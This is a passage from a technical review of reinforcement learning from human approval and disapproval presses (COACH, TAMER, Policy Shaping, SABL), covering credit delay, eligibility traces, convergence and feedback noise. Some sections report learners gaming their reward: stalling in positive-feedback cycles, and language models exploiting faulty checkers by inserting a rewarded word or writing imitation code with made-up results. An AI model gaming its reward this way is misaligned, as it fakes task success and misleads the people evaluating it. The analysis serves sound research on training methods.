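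The right delay depends on the person and the task. Arumugam and colleagues, who trained a character in the video game Minecraft, settled on a delay of one step, which they give as just over a second. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, note that earlier studies used different delay windows. Their trainers gave continuous ratings by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, and the researchers shifted all the ratings by one constant delay. But a person's delay can vary from moment to moment with concentration and the complexity of the situation. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that existing algorithms can learn worse with feedback than without it if they treat late responses as immediate.

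For example, a learner has three equally likely actions and stays in the same state. Its learning rate is 0.5, its delay is one step and its decay rate is 0.5. It goes left, then forward, then right. The trainer likes the forward move but presses the button while the learner is going right.

| Step | Action taken | Action added to the trace | Trace (left, right, forward) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
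| 1 | Left | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Forward | Left | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | Right | Forward | 0, −0.50, +0.50 | +1 |

At step 3 the learner halves the old trace and adds the entries for going forward, which are −0.33 for left, −0.33 for right and +0.67 for forward. The press then changes the scores by half the new trace, which is 0, −0.25 and +0.25 in the same order. The probability of going forward rises to 0.42, and the probability of going right falls to 0.25. The probability of going left stays close to a third because left was the previous action and gets partial credit.

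With the delay set to zero, the same press would credit going right. The trace at step 3 would be −0.33, +0.42 and −0.08. The probability of going right would rise to 0.41, and the probability of going forward, the good move the trainer was approving, would fall to 0.32.

### How far back should a press reach?

MacGlashan and colleagues gave the TurtleBot two traces, and the button the trainer pressed determined which one was used. The +1 and −1 buttons used a decay rate of 0.95, which leaves an action with about 40% of its weight after 18 steps, enough to cover a trainer who takes 0.8 seconds to respond. After a full second, about a fifth of the weight remains. The +4 button used a decay rate of 0.9999. An action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight at that rate, so one press reinforces a long sequence of behaviour, including any mistakes in it. Disapproval had no equivalent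 button, so the trainer could only penalise the last second or so of behaviour.

Long traces are useful when the trainer responds only to outcomes. MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH in their simulated grid with feedback of +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering forbidden cells and nothing for other moves. Without a lasting trace ($\lambda=0$), COACH did badly because the +5 reinforced only the final step. With $\lambda=0.9$, it learned to behave reasonably, though more slowly than Q-learning.

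With a trace, an action also gets credit for later presses. Ignoring the delay, its credit is the press that follows it at once, plus $\lambda$ times the next one, plus $\lambda^2$ times the one after that. This is a discounted sum of future presses, with the decay rate $\lambda$ as the discount factor, so COACH with a long trace comes close to treating presses as rewards to accumulate. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that if the presses were exact advantages, the extra terms would add noise but no bias, because later advantages average to zero whatever the earlier action was.

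People tend to give more approval than disapproval, so a learner with a long trace could fall into the kind of loop that kept Q-learning from reaching the goal. COACH did well in the grid when every correct step was praised, but MacGlashan and colleagues ran that test with $\lambda=0$, so it is not evidence about long traces. The decay rate also only partly replaces the discount factor. It fades the record of past actions, whereas a discount factor in the policy gradient also gives less weight to states that the learner reaches late in an episode.

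Suhr and Artzi spread credit by a simpler rule. In their data, only about 63.1% of actions received feedback directly. An action without feedback takes the label of the next labelled action, if there is one within eight actions, and the label does not weaken with distance. They made exceptions to prevent errors they had noticed. For example, if a user disapproved of a decision to stop, they did not apply that disapproval to the moves before it. The rule raised coverage to 82.2% of actions without increasing the share of wrong labels, which was about 7% in a sample they checked by hand. This suggests that people often mean one press to cover several actions, at least when following an instruction takes many small moves.

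### What the trainer would have to know

If a trainer tried to report exact advantages, misjudging how well the learner usually does in a state would do no harm, because that error acts only as a baseline. But the trainer would also have to judge the action's value, which depends on what the learner will do next. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a safe detour worth 5 or by a narrow bridge, where success is worth 10 and falling off is worth −10. A beginner that gets across 30% of the time should expect −4 from the bridge, while an expert that succeeds 95% of the time should expect 9. An exact trainer would therefore disapprove when the beginner heads for the bridge but approve when the expert does.

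A trainer who imagines a competent crossing would approve both times. TAMER's assumption that trainers have already considered the consequences does not specify whose future behaviour they have in mind. Approving the bridge could still be good teaching if the robot will learn to cross it, even though that approval does not match the value in the formula.

Watching the learner gives only a rough picture of its policy and of how the policy changes. A trainer who sees 20 decisions in the same state has a 36% chance of never seeing an action that has probability 0.05. After the single approval that raised the third action's probability from 0.33 to 0.45, a trainer would have to watch about 60 more decisions in that state to distinguish the change clearly from chance. Researchers have paid little attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy, according to *Assessing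 Policy Updates* (2025).

Arumugam and colleagues had the learner always take its most probable action. The theory behind their update requires it to choose at random according to its probabilities, but they judged that a trainer could not follow such erratic behaviour. If three actions start out equally probable, one approval visibly changes the learner's behaviour, because it then takes the approved action every time. However, a learner with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 behaves exactly like one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The trainer therefore cannot see how strongly the learner prefers an action, although the size of the next update depends on it.

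The trainer may also misjudge what the learner perceives. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a robot called Nexi to move in relation to an object the trainer carried. Sessions failed most often because the trainer did not realise that the tracking cameras had lost the object, so the researchers added an alarm. There was also a delay between Nexi choosing a new action and starting to move, so the software could credit a button press to the wrong choice. They made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see it and respond. COACH would face both problems, because it also has to match what a person saw with what the robot was doing.

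### What the method saves, and what happens when the trainer leaves

Because the learner has no critic or reward model, it stores and fits very little. Besides the policy, the TurtleBot needs two traces, each with as many numbers as the policy has parameters, and its last few states and actions. The first press changes the policy immediately because no second function has to become accurate first. The learner uses each press once and then discards it, so it doesn't have to reconcile an early "good" with a later "bad" for the same action.

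Without a trained critic, nothing fills the gaps between a person's presses or smooths out errors. The TurtleBot takes thirty actions a second. A critic would estimate the advantage after each one, but a person responds to only a few. A mistaken press changes the policy directly, and correcting it takes more presses.

The policy stops changing when the trainer leaves. This is fine if the behaviour is finished, but the robot cannot improve or adapt to a new room. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, note that methods for live feedback typically assume that the person stays involved. Learning a model of the trainer does not by itself remove this limit. TAMER learns such a model but also makes no update without feedback. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, and their programs mostly played with a fixed policy after that. However, a model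 of the trainer can supply ratings for further training. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues fitted a network to ten minutes of a person's ratings, then used the network's ratings to continue training for another ten.

A direct method can only reuse feedback the trainer has already given, and Deep COACH does this throughout training. It stores short stretches of behaviour that end in an approval or disapproval, and learns from a random batch of them at every step. One approval can therefore change the policy many times, and the policy keeps changing even while the trainer is silent. Each update includes the standard ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, to correct for changes in the policy since the behaviour was recorded.

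That ratio does not correct for an outdated judgement. In the earlier example of a beginner and an expert, the middle action has a probability of 0.05 for both, so the ratio is 1. A "good" given during the beginner's training would therefore push the expert towards the middle action at full strength, even though that action's advantage has fallen from +0.85 to −0.85.

Old disapprovals can also lower an action's score without limit, because each repeated "bad" lowers it by nearly the full learning rate once the action is rare. Suhr and Artzi, who retrain their policy on all past feedback after each round of games, multiply each update by the same kind of ratio but cap it at 1. If a disapproved action is now ten times rarer than when the person judged it, the update from that disapproval is multiplied by a tenth.

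## When does this lead to a good policy, and what does a bare yes or no lose?

COACH comes with a conditional guarantee. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the learner climbs towards a local optimum if the trainer's average feedback on each action satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid s,a]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-v(s),$$

where $v(s)$ is any baseline. A trainer who reports action values meets the condition with $v(s)=0$, and one who reports advantages meets it with $v(s)=V^\pi(s)$. Single presses may be noisy, because the condition concerns only their average. Doubling every press is harmless too, since it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

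The result also assumes that the learner draws its actions from its current policy, that it visits states in the proportions the discounted objective calls for, and that its learning rate shrinks suitably over time. Even then, it guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a stronger result for a learner with one state and a softmax policy. With exact gradients, the learner approaches the best action, and its shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates, though the constant can be enormous. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), which covers actions that share parameters, notes that these methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

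An eligibility trace removes most of the freedom to choose $v(s)$, though MacGlashan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Suppose a trainer reports exact action values, and two routes lead to the same reward of 10, one after a single action and the other after three. Without discounting, every action on either route is worth 10. A learner whose trace never fades credits the first action of the short route with 10 and the first action of the long route with 30, the sum of the feedback for all three actions, so it prefers the longer route. This would not happen if the trainer reported exact advantages instead.

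### Three kinds of feedback

Real trainers may not report advantages. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues consider three kinds of feedback a trainer might give. Reward feedback is the immediate reward for the action. Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback is the advantage under the learner's current policy.

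A variant called E-COACH (Episodic COACH) is meant to work with all three. Its trace starts at zero in each episode and does not decay. At step $t$ the learner adds $g_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ to the trace, then changes its parameters by the product of the learning rate, $\gamma^t$, the feedback and the trace. The factor $\gamma^t$ is new, and it makes feedback count for less later in the episode.

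The proof for reward feedback rearranges a sum. Over an episode, the updates add up to

$$\sum_{\tau}\gamma^{\tau}f_{\tau}\sum_{t\le\tau}g_t=\sum_t\gamma^t g_t\left(f_t+\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2f_{t+2}+\dots\right).$$

If the feedback is reward, the bracket averages to the action value, and the whole expression is the policy gradient for the discounted objective. If the feedback is advantage, every term in the bracket after the first averages to zero, leaving the action's advantage, which also gives the policy gradient. In both cases the learner approaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead upwards. The argument treats the policy as fixed during an episode, but the algorithm changes it at every time step, so strictly the argument describes learning with small updates.

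### The missing discount factor

The original COACH has no factor $\gamma^t$, and Shah and colleagues give a five-state example in which this can lead to the wrong choice. The learner starts in the middle. Going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 and then nothing. Left is worth $4+10\gamma$ and right is worth 10, so left is better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6. With reward feedback and a trace that never fades, the original COACH adds up the rewards without discounting them, which gives 14 for left and 10 for right. It therefore goes left even if the trainer's discount factor is 0.5, which makes left worth only 9.

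The example is weaker than it looks, because a fading trace would correct it. With the decay rate $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the first action gets the correct credit of 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Fading cannot reproduce the factor $\gamma^t$ in front of the bracket, but if every state has its own parameters, that factor affects only how fast the learner improves in each state and does not change the best policy. The factor matters when states share parameters and the learner has to trade one state off against another.

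*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) describes a case in which such a trade-off leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability of choosing action A over action B in every state. Always choosing A earns +1, then −2, then +100, and always choosing B earns −1, then +2, then −100. The second choice also determines the third reward. With $\gamma=0$ only the first reward counts, so the correct update considers only the first choice, where A is better by 2. Without the factor, the update gives the second choice equal weight, and B's immediate reward there is higher by 4. The learner therefore moves towards always choosing B, which is the worst policy whether one counts only the first reward or all three.

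A version of COACH without a trace would also drift towards B if it were given exact advantages, because they produce the same average update as action values. Shah and colleagues, following the argument of MacGlashan and colleagues, say that the original COACH should converge under advantage feedback. That argument assumes that the learner meets states in discounted proportions, which a robot that updates as it goes does not do.

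Many other methods also leave out this factor. Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library do, although only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission. These algorithms work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. The omission leaves a gap in the guarantee, but there is little sign that it often ruins training. The gap disappears in tasks that end and have no discounting, because the factor is then always 1.

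### How a "yes" for every right step can reward stalling

Shah and colleagues treat the 1s and 0s of policy feedback as the rewards of a new task. If every optimal policy for the new task is also optimal for the original one, a learner that is nearly optimal on the new task also does well on the original. Their theorem assumes that E-COACH gets close to an optimal policy, but for reward feedback they show only that it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point.

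The bound on the loss, $W\delta$, is also flawed. Here $\delta$ measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of an optimal policy, and $W$ is the largest magnitude of a value at the start state. Suppose the start state leads to a second state, where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.1$, the start state is worth 1. A learner that always takes the wrong action in the second state loses all of that value, but the bound is only 0.2. Taking $W$ as the largest value over all states and actions fixes the bound.

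A more serious problem arises in tasks that end at a goal. The proof values the target policy at $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ for ever, as if the trainer never stopped approving. If the episode ends, so do the approvals. Consider a learner one step from the goal. Finishing earns a single 1. Stepping back earns 0, but the next step forward earns 1, and the learner can then step back again. This is worth

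$$\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},$$

or about 4.7 with $\gamma=0.9$. Stalling beats finishing whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. The theorem therefore fails here, through the same sort of positive reward cycle that kept Q-learning from the goal in the earlier grid.

A learner could settle on a good local optimum and never find the cycle, but in this example even a beginner's policy changes in the wrong direction on average. Suppose the beginner chooses at random in both states, and the only wrong move in the farther state is to stay put. With $\gamma=0.9$, stepping back is then worth about 1.88 and finishing is worth 1, so the average update makes finishing less likely. E-COACH did well with policy feedback in the paper's grid simulation, but the theorem does not explain why.

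The trainer can fix the problem by changing the reward values. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the highest reward available in every state is 0, then always taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. A trainer who gives 0 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one meets that condition, and stalling can't earn a total above 0. Giving +1 and −1 also removes the two-step cycle, which is then worth about −0.53, but it would not remove a cycle with three right steps and one wrong one.

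Removing the trace also works. Each press then affects only the action it concerns, so the 1s and 0s don't add up, and they move the learner towards the target action in every state. A learner that fails with a full trace can therefore succeed without one on the same presses.

### What a press does on average

The guarantee asks for feedback that averages to an action value minus a baseline, and a bare "good" or "bad" rarely does. To find out what such a signal teaches, take a learner with one state, a softmax policy and no trace. Neither MacGlashan and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues derive the formula below, but it follows directly from the softmax gradient. Let $\pi_b$ be the probability of action $b$ and $m_b$ the average feedback that $b$ receives. Taking $b$ changes its score by $\alpha f(1-\pi_b)$, and taking any other action changes it by $-\alpha f\pi_b$. Averaging over all actions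 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_b]=\alpha\left(\pi_b m_b-\pi_b\sum_a\pi_a m_a\right)=\alpha\,\pi_b\,(m_b-\bar m),\qquad \bar m=\sum_a\pi_a m_a.$$

An action's score rises on average only if its feedback is better than the learner's average feedback. If the trainer approves of one action 60% of the time and another 90%, the first action's score falls, even though most of its feedback is "good".

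*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related rule for language models that learn from an automatic checker. The model produces several answers, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and the update compares each mark with the group's average. The paper compares this rule to natural selection, in which a type spreads if its fitness is above the population's average. The checker takes the place of the trainer, so results on faulty checkers also bear on faulty presses.

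### Which errors cancel

If a trainer is equally generous toward every action, the extra approval cancels on average, as any baseline does, because it raises $m_b$ and $\bar m$ equally. With a long trace, it does not cancel if actions affect how long the episode lasts, because the extra approval accumulates until the episode ends.

Random slips harm learning more than generosity does, but they don't change the direction of the average update if they happen less than half the time. If the trainer presses the wrong button with probability $e$, whatever the action, a press that should average $m_b$ averages $(1-2e)m_b$, so the average update shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. The random scatter of the updates does not shrink. With 20% errors, the learner needs about 1.7 times as many presses to move the same distance, and with 40% it needs five times as many. At 50% the presses contain no information,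 and above that the learner moves in the wrong direction.

A trainer may make the two kinds of error at different rates. If the trainer approves of bad actions with probability $\rho^+$ and disapproves of good ones with probability $\rho^-$, the factor becomes $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. A trainer who approves of 30% of bad actions and disapproves of 10% of good ones therefore slows learning as much as one who misjudges 20% of each. Rad and colleagues derive this factor for their checkers and predict that, as long as $J$ is positive, errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. When they trained a model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the marks it received, accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$.

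Feedback errors can change the final policy if training also pushes the policy towards something other than approval. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that errors make the final accuracy strictly lower when training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. The errors weaken the average feedback but not the penalty. The same should hold for Deep COACH, because it pushes the policy towards equal action probabilities. Suppose one of two actions deserves +1 and the other −1, and this push has a strength of 1, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the average feedback. The final policy then chooses the better action 88% of the time if the feedback is perfect and 77% of the time if 20% of it is wrong.

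Experiments show that tolerance for random errors varies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the marks for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4 and the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

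Errors that depend on the action do not cancel, because they can change which action earns the most approval. Suppose a trainer approves of the correct action 90% of the time, an obviously wrong action 10% of the time, and an impressive-looking wrong action 95% of the time. With approval scored as +1 and disapproval as −1, the averages are +0.8, −0.8 and +0.9. If the learner starts by choosing the impressive action 2% of the time and the others equally often, the trainer errs on only about 12% of presses. Uniform errors at that rate would shrink the updates by about a quarter. Here the correct action gains at first, but the learner eventually settles on the impressive one because its average is highest, and the trainer is then wrong 95% of the time. The theorem that guarantees convergence in one state only guarantees convergence to the action with the most approval, even if that action is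 wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect with language models that learned to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a perfect checker so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to working that was mostly sound, and their accuracy improved but levelled off too low. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Random errors and wrongly rejected formats mostly just delayed learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models did not exploit a word that the checker rewarded only half the time. This matches the formula, because such a word brings less reward than the average for a learner that usually gets the sum right.

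These cancellations, like that of any baseline, depend on the learner sampling actions from its current policy. If the trainer judges actions from another policy $\mu$ and the learner doesn't correct for this, the score of $b$ changes on average by $\alpha(\mu_b m_b-\pi_b\sum_a\mu_a m_a)$. Adding a constant $c$ to every press now adds $\alpha c(\mu_b-\pi_b)$ to that change, so a trainer who is too generous moves the learner towards whatever policy produced the data. If the expert from the earlier example learns from a beginner's recorded actions and the trainer was half a point too generous, the score of the worst action rises on average by an extra 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.425 times the learning rate.

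Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that such a shift can help when a language model learns from stored outputs, because it can keep the model close to what the data cover well. Harshness has the opposite effect and adds to the limitless push away from old disapproved actions. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also describes this push for language models.

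A learner that always takes its most probable action, as Deep COACH does, also breaks the assumption. It never compares an action with the alternatives, so any action that earns more "goods" than "bads" becomes more entrenched, even if another would earn far more approval. Generous feedback then does real harm, because it leads the learner to treat slightly bad actions as acceptable.

### What a sign loses

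Now suppose the trainer always judges the sign of an advantage correctly, but presses only +1 or −1. For the beginner choosing between actions worth 0, 1 and 2, the average changes per unit of learning rate are as follows.

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Average change with exact advantages | Average change with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.90 | −0.15 | −0.135 | −0.18 |
| Middle | 0.05 | +0.85 | +0.0425 | +0.09 |
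| Best | 0.05 | +1.85 | +0.0925 | +0.09 |

When feedback gives only the sign of the advantage, the middle and best actions gain equally. This loss is temporary if the trainer judges actions against the learner's current performance. Once the learner's average reward exceeds 1, the middle action's advantage turns negative, the trainer starts to disapprove of it, and the best action pulls ahead.

In fact, exact signs never make the average update harmful in a single state. To see this, write $s_b$ for the sign of the advantage $A_b$ and $\bar s$ for the average sign under the policy. For small steps, the rate at which the expected reward rises is proportional to

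$$\sum_b\pi_b^2A_b(s_b-\bar s)=\sum_b\pi_b^2\left(|A_b|-\bar s A_b\right).$$

No term can be negative, because $\bar s$ lies between −1 and 1. The same holds across many states if each state has its own parameters.

The argument fails if the trainer's standard stays fixed. A trainer who always approves of both the middle and best actions gives the learner no way to tell them apart, so the beginner ends up, on average, choosing each half the time and earning 1.5 instead of 2. If this trainer reported the numbers 0, 1 and 2, a fixed standard would be harmless because it would act as a baseline. When the feedback is only a sign, the standard determines which differences the learner can detect. Policy-dependent feedback is therefore more valuable when the trainer can say only yes or no than when the trainer can give numbers.

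Signs do more damage when states share parameters. Suppose a robot cannot tell dry floors from wet ones, so a single parameter controls how often it drives fast on both. On the 60% of floors that are dry, driving fast has an advantage of +0.1, because it saves a little time. On the wet 40% it has an advantage of −1, because the robot skids. The average advantage is

$$0.6\times0.1+0.4\times(-1)=-0.34,$$

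so the robot should slow down. The signs average 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the robot learns to drive fast. Every press was correct, but the signs counted cases and ignored how much was at stake in each.

The same thing can happen in a single state if the trainer judges results instead of decisions. An action that has a slightly good result 60% of the time and a very bad one 40% of the time gets mostly approval. A trainer who judged the decision by its expected result would disapprove every time.

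A trainer can convey size through how often they approve. Suppose no advantage is larger than $M$ in either direction, and the trainer presses "good" with probability

$$P(\text{good})=\frac12+\frac{A}{2M}$$

and "bad" otherwise. The average press is then $A/M$. That meets the convergence condition up to a constant scale, so the average update points in exactly the right direction. With $M=1$, the trainer approves of driving fast on a dry floor 55% of the time and never on a wet one, and the average press is −0.34. The price is noise. At a 55% approval rate, it takes about 400 presses before the average is two standard errors above zero.

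Nobody would deliberately press buttons according to this formula, but hesitation could have a similar effect. Suppose the probability of approval follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives 55% for the small gain and 12% for the skid. The curve compresses the large advantage, but the average press is about −0.24, so the robot still learns to slow down. A hesitant trainer therefore teaches better than a decisive one in this example, but this depends on people wavering most when little is at stake. None of the experiments with sliders and virtual dogs tested whether they do.

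A trainer can also convey the size of a gain or loss by staying silent, which takes less effort. If the trainer ignores small gains and presses "bad" for every skid, the average feedback is 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, and the robot learns the right lesson without wavering.

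## How does this compare with methods that model the trainer?

COACH discards each button press after using it to change the policy. Other methods use the presses to estimate something about the trainer, such as the score the trainer would give each action or the action the trainer considers right, and then choose actions based on that estimate. This way, a learner can learn more from each press, but only if trainers press buttons roughly as the method assumes.

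### Predicting the trainer's next press

TAMER is a regression, which means that it fits a function to examples. Each press is an example, and the function $\hat H(s,a)$ predicts the feedback for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest version, the learner keeps a separate prediction for every state and action. When a press $h$ arrives, the learner moves the prediction part of the way towards it:

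$$\hat H(s,a)\leftarrow\hat H(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[h-\hat H(s,a)\big].$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a starting prediction of 0, one "good" raises the prediction to 0.2, a second to 0.36 and a third to 0.49. The prediction approaches 1 but never passes it, whereas in COACH every further "good" raises the action's score again. Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of features instead of separate predictions, so a press also changed the predictions for similar situations. Their learner ignores silence, because a silent trainer may be distracted or already satisfied.

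The learner takes the action with the highest prediction, so the predictions have to be in the right order but not accurate. Knox and Stone found that for many tasks the learner did not need to experiment at random. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its prediction falls until another action has a higher one, and the learner tries that instead. This fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists. If the trainer approves the first acceptable action, its prediction rises above those of the untried actions, which stay at 0, and the learner never tries them.

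When decisions come quickly, TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent actions. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the learner chose an action about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone treated every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The learner compares the press with the average of its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and changes each prediction in proportion to its share. If all the predictions are 0 and the step size is 0.2, a "good" raises them by 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. TAMER has no equivalent of COACH's long trace, which lets a trainer approve a whole sequence of actions.

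### Why looking one step ahead avoids reward cycles

TAMER avoids the loop that kept Q-learning from the goal. Next to the goal, it compares only the feedback it predicts for each possible next action, which is 5 for arriving and 0 for stepping back, so it moves to the goal. It does not count praise it could collect later, because it assumes that the trainer has already taken an action's consequences into account.

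TAMER has no incentive to go round in circles, but it can still do so by accident. Some people in the garden experiment rewarded steps along the path in either direction. In the middle of the path, TAMER would then predict the same feedback for stepping forward and stepping back, so it could wander back and forth.

Because TAMER looks only one step ahead, it also learns very little from a trainer who responds only to outcomes. In the earlier five-state example, a TAMER learner trained on the rewards moves right to get the immediate 10, even though moving left is worth 13 with a discount factor of 0.9. Knox and Stone later combined TAMER's learned predictions with planning, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of a task.

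### Counting presses as evidence

If "good" means "that was the right action", it makes more sense to estimate a probability than a score. Poole and Lee describe this as the difference between classification and regression. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, take the first approach. (MacGlashan and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated training habit, in which the trainer rewards improvement.)

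Suppose the trainer labels an action correctly with probability $C$, and an action has received $r$ labels of "right" and $w$ of "wrong". If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is $C^r(1-C)^w$. If it is wrong, the probability is $(1-C)^rC^w$. From even odds, Bayes' rule then gives the Advise formula from earlier, in which only the number of net approvals, $D=r-w$, matters:

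$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^D}{C^D+(1-C)^D}.$$

With $C=0.8$, ten "rights" and seven "wrongs" give the same answer as three "rights" alone, about 0.98.

The formula assumes that the trainer's errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Three approvals from one misunderstanding would leave the learner 98% confident in a wrong action.

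When exactly one action can be right in each state, the probability of each action is proportional to $(C/(1-C))^D$. This is a softmax in which every "right" adds $\ln(C/(1-C))$ to the action's score and every "wrong" subtracts it. The variant of COACH on the TurtleBot changes the chosen action's score directly, so if it has no trace and no shared features, it produces the same policy, even though it interprets a press very differently. A learning rate of 0.5 corresponds to a trainer who is right 62% of the time.

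A NeurIPS reviewer of *Policy Shaping* objected that counting labels essentially converts them to values, which the paper had claimed to avoid. The algebra supports this objection, but *Policy Shaping* ties the size of the conversion to the trainer's reliability, which a researcher could measure, while a learning rate is usually chosen by trial and error.

Griffith and colleagues designed the method for learners that also receive an ordinary reward. The learner multiplies each action's probability according to its own experience by its probability according to the feedback, then rescales the products to sum to 1. For example, if two actions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 according to experience, and 0.2 and 0.8 according to feedback, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the learner takes the second action 73% of the time.

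The Policy Shaping experiments used simulated trainers and small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In six of eight tests, Policy Shaping had a larger average gain than all three methods that converted feedback to numbers. It still helped when the trainer commented on every action but was right only 55% of the time. It gave almost no benefit when a perfectly accurate trainer commented on only one action in ten.

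The method also needs a reasonable estimate of $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the learner assumed 0.55, it did little better than without feedback. Assuming perfect reliability sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare. With $C=1$, a single mistaken "wrong" rules out an action.

Cederborg and colleagues replaced the simulated trainer with 26 people, who judged recorded games of Pac-Man. The learner assumed $C=0.7$. On one of the two boards, its average score over 1,000 games was 354 without feedback, 372 with a simulated trainer's feedback and 413 with people's feedback. People's feedback probably helped more because they recognised several ways to win, whereas the simulated trainer's feedback was based on one winning strategy and was often negative for any other.

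### When silence is informative

COACH, TAMER and Policy Shaping learn nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. But a dog trainer may reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour, so withholding a treat can signal disapproval. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) presents a method based on this idea, called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning).

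SABL describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$, stays silent after an apparently right action with probability $\mu^+$, and stays silent after an apparently wrong one with probability $\mu^-$. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^++\varepsilon\mu^-,$$
$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^++(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-.$$

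If a trainer misjudges 10% of actions and stays silent after 10% of the actions that seem right ($\mu^+=0.1$) and 90% of those that seem wrong ($\mu^-=0.9$), silence follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. Each silence therefore divides the odds that an action is right by about 4.6, while an explicit "bad" divides them by 9. For a trainer who mostly punishes, silence is mild approval. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are equal, silence carries no information, and SABL gives the same answer as Policy Shaping with one right action and $C=1-\varepsilon$.

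How much a learner can infer from a trainer's silence depends on the trainer. In two studies with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues found that trainers usually rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125 of 227 sessions. They usually responded to both in another 93 sessions and mainly punished in only 6. But the researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups. In three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, trainers usually responded to both kinds of action in 446 of 519 sessions and mainly rewarded in only 59.

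If the learner assumed the wrong trainer strategy, it would mistake criticism for approval, or the reverse. A version called I-SABL therefore estimates the trainer's strategy during training. Where explicit feedback has already made the right action clear, the learner can compare how often silence followed right and wrong actions. It then uses that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

Cederborg and colleagues also examined silence, which followed about 30% of the actions in their study. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even when the instructions had told people that the learner would take it to mean bad play. This is weak evidence about what people meant by silence, because the recorded games were better than random play. Marking every action as "good" also worked better than marking every action as "bad".

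A learner that interprets silence also needs a way to detect when the trainer has left. With the numbers above, three silences are enough to make SABL abandon an action that had earned two "goods". Loftin and colleagues' studies avoided this problem by having participants press a button when training was complete. A trainer who stays but praises an action less as the learner masters it could have the same effect. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that both SABL and Policy Shaping assume feedback does not depend on the learner's current policy, so neither accounts for this.

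Later work applies the idea of uncertain feedback to tasks with too many states to keep a separate count for each. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz train a neural network to estimate whether an action is right, treating each binary press as an imperfect clue. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average. Poole and Lee note that when software detects approval from facial expressions or brain activity, its errors add to the person's.

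### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

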